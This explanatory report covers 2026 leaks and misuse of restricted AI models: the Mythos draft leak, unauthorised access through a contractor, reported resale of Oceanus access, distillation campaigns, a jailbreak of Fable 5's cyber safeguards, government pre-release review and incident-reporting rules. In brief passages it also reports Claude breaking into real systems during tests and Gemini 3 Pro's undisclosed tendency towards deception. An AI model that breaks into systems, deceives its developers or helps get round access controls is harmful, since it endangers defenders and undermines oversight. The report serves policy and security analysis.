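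On that estimate, an AI company that took over the whole segment would remove 1.2% of the sector's potential sales, a figure about a quarter the size of the fund's 4.5% fall. The comparison is rough, because a share price reflects profits far into the future and investors may have expected AI to move into other parts of the business too. Investors also made some distinction between companies. Tenable, which fell furthest, manages vulnerabilities for its customers, and Berenberg agreed that the news was bad for companies of that kind.

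The news could also be read as good for the sector. An analyst cited by solomonneas.dev argued that companies facing attacks at machine speed would have to buy more AI-based security. On 7 April Anthropic named two companies whose shares had fallen, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, among the launch partners that would help defend against the model. Both may already have been using it when their shares fell.

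The price falls also reflect whatever else moved the market that day, so they measure the leak's effect only roughly. Security shares had also dipped in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, so investors were already nervous. But the timing and size of the falls make the leak the most likely main cause, and the falls are its best-documented effect. Regulation FD did not cover the leak, because it governs what listed companies disclose about themselves, and Anthropic was not yet listed.

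### Earlier warning for officials and defenders

The US government also learned about Mythos directly from Anthropic. On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic later told Platformer that before launching Glasswing it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. It is unclear whether these briefings began before 26 March or whether the leak sped them up.

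The most visible official response came after the launch. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with bank CEOs in the week of 7 April. If the leaked draft had alarmed them enough, they could have held the meeting a week earlier. They may have wanted evidence first, or the private briefings may have persuaded them the matter could wait.

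A briefing was also much less useful than access to the model. On 21 April, CISA still could not use Mythos Preview, although other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had by then been using it without permission since launch day.

Because of the leak, security teams outside the early-access group learned up to 12 days sooner that better attack tools were coming. They could use that time to install overdue updates or ask for a larger budget. But Anthropic had not named any flaws in the published extracts, so the teams had nothing specific to patch. At launch it described a few flaws that software makers had already fixed and published only hashes for many others. The practical advice from Axios was to stop employees from connecting AI agents to sensitive systems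 without supervision, which was sensible regardless of Mythos.

Defenders excluded from Glasswing had the same problem after launch. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC, in comments translated by ChinaTalk, noted that Chinese security companies use much of the same open-source software as Glasswing's partners but would have to search it for flaws on their own. The analysts expected higher costs and longer periods of exposure. Public patches for shared software would narrow this gap, but only after the partners had found the flaws and the software's developers had fixed them.

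### Whether knowledge adds danger without access

News of a hacking model can lead more people to attempt attacks, or lead attackers to try harder, even though it gives them no new tools. It can also prompt defenders to prepare.

A little arithmetic shows how these effects compare. If attackers make N attempts in a month and each has a probability p of success, the expected number of break-ins is

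S = N × p.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 1% succeed, causing 10 break-ins. If a leaked announcement inspires 10% more attempts, the number of break-ins rises to 11. If the leak also prompts defenders to patch faster, so that only 0.9% of attempts succeed, the number is 1,100 × 0.009 = 9.9, slightly below the original 10.

More generally, if the news raises the number of attempts by a fraction a and lowers the chance of success by a fraction b, it multiplies break-ins by (1 + a)(1 − b). Break-ins fall when b is greater than a/(1 + a). For example, if attempts rise by 10%, defenders need to cut the chance of success by more than about 9.1% for break-ins to fall.

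Access to the model would raise the number of break-ins much more. If attackers used the model in 100 of the original 1,000 attempts, and a tenth of those succeeded, they would achieve 10 break-ins with it and 9 without it, for a total of 19. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or b for the Mythos leak. But they show why losing control of the model would have been worse than losing control of the blog post, unless the post had inspired an enormous number of new attacks.

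Attackers already had good reasons to try AI before the Mythos draft was exposed. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in working software. Someone who followed this news already knew that AI hacking was possible and would have learned from the draft only how far it had advanced.

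Still, a hint can be useful if existing tools can do more than people have tried. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that researchers had already used older models with targeted prompts to produce sophisticated exploits in hours. It adds that weaker models built into purpose-made systems have sometimes outperformed stronger ones. An attacker encouraged by the draft might therefore have got more out of a model already on sale. But those methods worked before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, which limits how much the leak can be blamed.

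Rivals learned slightly more from the draft, which revealed that Anthropic had trained a model that was larger than Opus, costly to run and much better at hacking than earlier models. That would encourage a competitor that was unsure whether a bigger model was worth the money, but it didn't explain how to build one. Axios reported on 29 March that officials and AI executives already expected OpenAI and other companies to release models with similar abilities soon. A competitor that close to finishing its own model had little use for the information, and there is no evidence that any company changed its plans because of it.

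Rivals and attackers learned far more from the launch on 7 April than from the draft. Anthropic published test results, described how Mythos had chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine, and released a technical account of its methods for finding flaws. If such knowledge is a serious danger even without access to the model, most of that danger came from what Anthropic chose to publish. The company evidently thought defenders needed the information more than attackers did.

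### Alarm, warning and marketing

The complaint that the leak spread alarm without evidence is strongest for the days just after it. Investors sold shares because of an unfinished announcement, and Axios called Mythos "a hacker's dream weapon" before outsiders could check the claim. Independent results arrived only in April, when the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests. These included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models but could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

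Anthropic was therefore right that the model was ahead of others, but Axios claimed more than the tests showed when it described an AI that could break into corporate and government systems with "wild sophistication and precision". The prediction of a coming wave of such models was more accurate. By September, OpenAI had judged Astra capable of attacking many well-protected systems.

The case for telling the public is that other people's computers were at risk. By late March Anthropic had shared the model with selected customers, while hospitals, banks and ordinary users had heard nothing. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company's own policy obliged it to publish an updated risk analysis once outside partners had the model. The policy did not define "public deployment", so Anthropic could have argued that a limited trial did not count.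 The essay also argues that internal use alone may have triggered the duty, though it considers this argument weaker. The earliest deadline it calculates is 25 March, a day before Fortune's story.

An earlier risk analysis would have served the public better than the leak did because it would have included evidence, though it would not have told a hospital which software to update. Anthropic's plan to fix flaws before describing them was sound, and the company could have published a general warning in March without undermining that plan. It owed the public roughly the information that leaked, along with some test results to judge it by.

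Some people suspected that the warnings were advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with this view, noting that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public and then released a version with guardrails two months later. Malik (2026) called Mythos "controlled revelation" and wrote that the proof did not exist in a form that would survive scrutiny. A writer for the Chinese outlet Founder Park, in ChinaTalk's translation, compared the business to a protection racket in which a company announces a threat, warns that enemies will soon have the same weapon, and then charges for its help. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing's participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote.

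Anthropic benefited from the attention, but the circumstances suggest that the leak was an accident. The draft was among thousands of files, including one about an employee's leave, and Anthropic closed access to them after Fortune got in touch. Five days later, it also leaked the source code of one of its most popular products, which would have made no sense as marketing.

The claims about Mythos also had more support than Malik acknowledged. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had patched a 27-year-old flaw that the model found, and the AI Security Institute had run its own tests of the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the launch as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", but some of those anecdotes were about flaws that others could examine. The claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws was harder to check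 in April, because most of the details were still secret.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reason for the restriction, that the software industry needed time to prepare. An anonymous Chinese security researcher interviewed by the outlet X.PIN agreed that large companies should get Mythos first, because the model lowered the skill needed to mount an attack. The later release of Fable 5 is consistent with that reasoning, because Anthropic had added its classifiers by then.

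## Unauthorised use of restricted models, April to June 2026

The draft that leaked in March revealed information about Claude Mythos but did not provide access to the model. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release through Project Glasswing, a small group of outsiders also gained access without authorisation and kept it for at least two weeks. In June, there were reports of a second access leak, involving a test model called Oceanus, but the evidence was much weaker.

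### The Discord group

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised access on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at another company. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) called the group's techniques ordinary and well known. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s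 restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the case as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model.

The group says it did nothing harmful. A member told Bloomberg, as quoted by Information Security Buzz, that they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", and Tech Brew reported that they had been building simple websites. SiliconANGLE added that they avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to avoid detection. If so, they held back at least partly because they feared Anthropic's monitoring, which might not deter someone who needed only one good exploit.

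Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it said it had detected no breach beyond the vendor and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not name the vendor or describe the full extent of the access. The date the group lost access and the investigation's findings are not publicly known.

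| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | Bloomberg, which saw a live demonstration | Strong, though Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating |
| They got in through a contractor | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic referred to a vendor environment | Strong |
| They began on 7 April | Bloomberg's source | Fair, since nobody has published logs |
| The access did not extend beyond the vendor | Anthropic | Fair, since the company can check its own systems but said this within days |
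| They used the model only for harmless tasks | The group and Bloomberg's source | Weak |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | Weak; Hackread reported no confirmed evidence |

Remaining preparation time has no clear value here, because Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and so had set no release date. The length of the unauthorised access is a better measure. The access also came at a bad time, because more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with the model were still unpatched on 7 April, according to a letter from 35 members of the US House of Representatives (2026). An intruder could have used the model to search for the same flaws before they were patched.

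Nobody has shown that any other group gained access to Mythos. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that if a random Discord forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". Lindner offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion, though China's government certainly has better hackers than a group of hobbyists. Tech Brew made the more defensible point that nobody can be sure other groups hadn't found a way in.

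### The Oceanus reports

On 3 June the name claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that follows unannounced AI products, reported that red teamers got access around the same day. It guessed that Oceanus was the next model in the Mythos line, and collected social media posts from 5 June in which users claimed to show the model's output. It did not mention resale or a pause in testing.

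Cyber Security News (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* that an unidentified person was reselling access to the model within hours of it reaching testers. The resale went through a Chinese proxy, a service that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, according to the article. Cyber Security News also reported that Anthropic then paused access for the wider group of testers while it investigated. It named no source for either claim, and its account of the timing was inconsistent. It first said the distribution was compromised before testing formally began, but later said the resale followed the start of testing.

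Cyber Security News called the reseller's reported price of $16 per million input tokens a premium rate, but Glasswing participants were to pay $25 for the same amount with Mythos Preview. The reseller would therefore have been offering a newer model for about a third less. It could have done so by using a stolen login or by passing off a cheaper model as Oceanus. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reported on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that proxies selling such access use stolen credentials and also substitute one model for another.

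VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* noted that Anthropic had published no announcement or model card for Oceanus and had not confirmed a pause. The name's appearance and the testers' access are plausible because developers routinely test models under temporary names, but the resale and the pause remain rumours.

If Anthropic did pause the testing, the pause probably had little effect on its release schedule. TestingCatalog had expected the new model in the second half of June, but Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 12 June, when a government order led it to withdraw them. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Oceanus may have been an early version of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but nobody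 has confirmed that either.

### What the developer can still control

The House members described the Mythos incident as "not model-weight theft". Anthropic could still close accounts, read logs, trace users and limit what they did. Meta and Mistral had none of these options once LLaMA and miqu were circulating as files.

In June, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the government order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU agency ENISA lost access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The developer of a hosted model can therefore shut out all users or only selected ones, provided it knows which accounts to close.

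Logs can help identify those accounts and the people behind them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

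Logs are also useful after an access leak involving a hacking model. If they record what the intruder asked and what the model answered, the developer can see which flaws the intruder found and warn the software makers. The developer has no such record after a weight leak.

The Discord group had access to Mythos for two weeks, and Anthropic has not said that it noticed before Bloomberg asked. Use through a contractor's account is hard to distinguish from the contractor's own work, especially if that work consists of testing unusual requests. Monitoring may also be weaker in test environments. When Anthropic reported in July on cybersecurity evaluations that had gone wrong, it said the models had run without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Testers need these safeguards off to see what a model can do, but their absence makes an access leak harder to contain.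 Anthropic has not said whether the contractor's environment in April was set up the same way.

Limits on use work better for a restricted model than for a public one. The February campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If each account had been active for 60 days, it would have averaged about 11 exchanges a day, so any cap low enough to stop the campaigns would also have blocked ordinary customers. Closing accounts did not stop the campaigns because the proxies replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A model that only approved organisations can use has far fewer accounts, so 20,000 new ones would be easy to notice. The greater danger with a restricted model is that someone shares an existing account.

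### What remains after access ends

A user whose account is closed still keeps what they learned, which with a model like Mythos could be a list of unpatched flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla said in April it had used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla's engineers know the code and could check the results, so an outsider would probably have learned less from the same model. But even one serious flaw would remain useful to an attacker until Mozilla fixed it and users installed the update.

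A competitor could also use the answers for distillation, by writing many prompts that exercise the abilities it wants and training its own model to imitate the good answers. It could also have the stronger model invent practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model to earn higher grades.

According to Anthropic, the three companies used both approaches. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind finished answers, and also used Claude for grading. MiniMax focused on coding and on getting Claude to use other software.

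| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can switch so quickly would benefit from leaked access to an unreleased model, because it could start collecting answers before the launch. Reselling access could have a similar effect even if no buyer intended to copy anything, since Qian found that Chinese proxies collect customers' prompts and outputs and sell them as training data.

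The February campaigns, however, used fake accounts on models that Anthropic already sold to the public, and did not follow a leak. They show what bulk access makes possible, but not what happened to Mythos or Oceanus. No one has reported that the Discord group trained a model. If five members had each typed 200 prompts a day for 14 days, they would have collected 14,000 answers, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's total and about a thousandth of MiniMax's. Software could have sent many more prompts, but it would have been more conspicuous.

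Anthropic's numbers deserve more confidence than its conclusions because it could count the exchanges on its own servers. It also said that other companies had seen some of the same users on their platforms. None of the three accused companies had responded by the time TechInformed published its report. Anthropic argued that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. This claim needs outside evidence, because Anthropic can't see their other training data and the claim would support its case for strict controls on chip exports to China.

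Distillation is also a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard practice begins. For Anthropic, the difference was that the companies had broken its terms and evaded its ban on commercial use in China.

A distilled copy is less useful to a thief than stolen weights. It learns only from the answers its makers collect, so a developer that detects the collection early can stop it and limit what the copy learns. The makers also need a capable model of their own and the chips to train it. The copy could still be dangerous. Anthropic expects such copies to lack the original's safeguards, which is reasonable because the makers choose what to imitate, but it published no tests of the copies.

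### The case for more testers and for fewer

The Discord group gained access through someone whose employer was supposed to help Anthropic. Similarly, an employee of an early customer leaked miqu, and artists testing Sora for OpenAI opened it to the public in protest. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at Glasswing's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and said that "the more they add to this elite group," the more likely it was that the wrong person would get the model.

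A simple calculation supports this point. If n people have access and each has an independent probability q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

L = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at one in a thousand, 50 people give a 5% chance of a leak and 3,000 people give a 95% chance. Adding testers also makes it likelier that someone will find a given problem. If g groups work independently and each has a probability d of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

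F = 1 − (1 − d)ᵍ.

Suppose that d is 20%. Then the number of groups and the number of people in each affect the two chances differently:

| Groups | People with access in each | Chance of finding the problem | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 89% | 22% |
| 20 | 25 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 10 | 99% | 18% |

Doubling the number of groups adds ten percentage points to the chance of finding the problem but nearly doubles the chance of a leak. But 20 groups of ten people are more likely to find the problem, and less likely to leak, than ten groups of 25. A developer that wants a variety of testers can therefore limit the risk of a leak by asking each organisation to give fewer people access.

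These probabilities are invented, and the formulas are too simple. Groups that use the same methods will miss the same problems, and a smaller team may find less. The risks from people who share an account are not independent either, since one careless colleague can expose it for everyone. But the calculation separates two numbers that a developer can control, which the phrase "more testers" combines.

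The best evidence for the value of outside scrutiny is what developers missed on their own. Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a tendency towards deception in certain circumstances, which Google left out of the model card. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described another case. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents in which Claude broke into real systems and had found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth in a set that the first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

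Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing records for METR to examine, which did not require giving METR a login to Claude. Sharing transcripts can therefore provide some scrutiny without giving more people access to the model, although transcripts may contain dangerous answers and need protection themselves. Transcripts cannot replace red teaming, because a tester has to use the model to find out whether a new jailbreak works.

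Tighter access also hinders legitimate users. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Independent researchers use the same routes. A pause like the one reported for Oceanus would have stopped every tester it covered because of one person's misconduct. OpenAI similarly stopped all its Sora testers when it suspended the whole programme.

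Restricting a model may even encourage people to seek unauthorised access. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge, like a capture-the-flag exercise. The Discord group already collected information about unreleased models, so Mackey's explanation is plausible for hobbyists. Criminals and governments would want a strong hacking model regardless of how its developer advertised it.

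### How access changed afterwards

After April, Anthropic faced immediate pressure both to limit access to its restricted models and to widen it. In their letter, House members from both parties said that the White House had reportedly opposed the company's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. The members wanted more vetted defenders to have such models, but with secure vendor environments, monitoring for abuse and a way to revoke access quickly. They also asked the government to plan for unauthorised access to a restricted model and for a successful distillation of one.

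Anthropic expanded the programme despite the April incident. In June, organisations from more than 15 countries joined, making the list about four times as long. The incident had therefore not persuaded Anthropic that keeping the group smaller was worth giving fewer defenders access. The expansion probably also increased the number of people who could leak access, unless each organisation gave the model to fewer staff.

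Anthropic later divided access to its security models by what users were allowed to do. Under its Cyber Verification Program, organisations can apply for Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access. Anthropic says independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals for Defense Access, but people who use Claude through another company's app cannot get Specialized Access there. The programme asks users to identify themselves, and verified users can do more security work without Claude blocking it.

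None of this proves that the Discord group changed Anthropic's policy. The company had tightened some account checks in February, before Mythos was public, and had always planned to bring in more defenders. It announced further changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after a misconfigured third-party test environment had given its models access to the internet. That failure also occurred in an outside vendor's environment, but Anthropic attributed the changes to the test incidents, not to the unauthorised use of Mythos in April.

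## Government review before release and the duties a leak triggers, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2026, government testers in London and Washington regularly had access to models before the public did, so a model's details could also leak from government offices. In June of that year, US officials twice changed who could use a new model. Developers may also have to notify government offices, among other bodies, when something goes wrong.

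### From testing agreements to an executive order

The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), followed soon after. Neither could legally compel developers to hand over models, so both relied on agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and other leading developers joined them in May 2026. The think tank relayed a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers could agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give officials time to identify threats without requiring Congress to pass a law.

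The law requires developers to give some government offices early information. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold for training compute, and this notice can come before the company announces the model. California requires large developers to send assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to its Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

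On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under this timetable, the government would have had Mythos Preview before the first members of Project Glasswing. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

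The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, but does not set out what should happen if an official or a partner leaks. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. A leak from the clearinghouse could be especially harmful because its files would probably describe unpatched flaws.

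### The June withdrawal and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department took two models off the market ten days after the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

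A reported jailbreak triggered the directive, and no leak was involved. According to CyberScoop, Amazon claimed in a threat intelligence report that it had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute.

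Commerce did not publish the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The article described the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national anywhere in the world.

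Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and disrupted customers already using the model. This criticism of the process is sound even if the danger was real. But Congress had not created a better process, and officials who believed attackers could get past Fable's safeguards had reason to act quickly.

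The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 off the market (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers to block the techniques in Amazon's report, and CAISI had stress-tested them. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said the classifiers worked 99.9% of the time but would also flag more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds much like licensing. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, according to GovConWire. The first was to provide pre-release access and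 evaluation.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The Information had revealed the plan earlier that day by reporting on a memo from Sam Altman to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI went ahead with the limited release on 26 June, the day after this information leak.

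TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the government made the request so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default because doing so would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

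The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman's public statement that OpenAI had intended an "open access launch" and switched to a limited preview at the government's request. No leak since 2019 is known to have changed a developer's plan as clearly. Altman gave both the original plan and the reason for the change, which most accounts of leaks leave out.

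### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but would not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but in September Axios reported that those involved were essentially relying on memory. The framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

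Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to four categories of records, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

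The index of withheld records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged communications within government. The privilege claim is hard to reconcile with showing the framework to the companies that are supposed to follow it. Secrecy would be easier to justify for any part that revealed how the classified cyber test works.

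In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute, which depends on American companies for most of the frontier models it tests. In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner also warned that a president could secretly favour one company or political party when deciding who gets early access. Conner presents this as hypothetical, but secret rules would make it difficult for outsiders to notice.

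Outsiders were also getting less information about test results. In June, administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo.

### What developers must report

Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

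| | What counts as an incident | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
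| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same list | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; death; other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |

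Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer falls outside them. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If criminals closely directed a model through a billion-dollar attack, the developer could argue that the definition did not apply.

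The deception clause is the main exception to the requirement of actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025, which included theft of weights and unauthorised use of a model, but only if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the wording close to California's.

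An incident report in California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, so the public may never see them. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A software company whose product was at risk would have no right to see them.

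### A leaked draft, an intruder and stolen weights

Applied to the three kinds of leak, the rules give the following results:

| | California | New York from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft announcement | No report | No report | No report |
| Unapproved use of a hosted model | Only if it leads to catastrophic harm or another listed incident | Same as California | Only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach or leads to another listed harm |
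| Stolen weights | Only after death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm | Same as California | Within five days |

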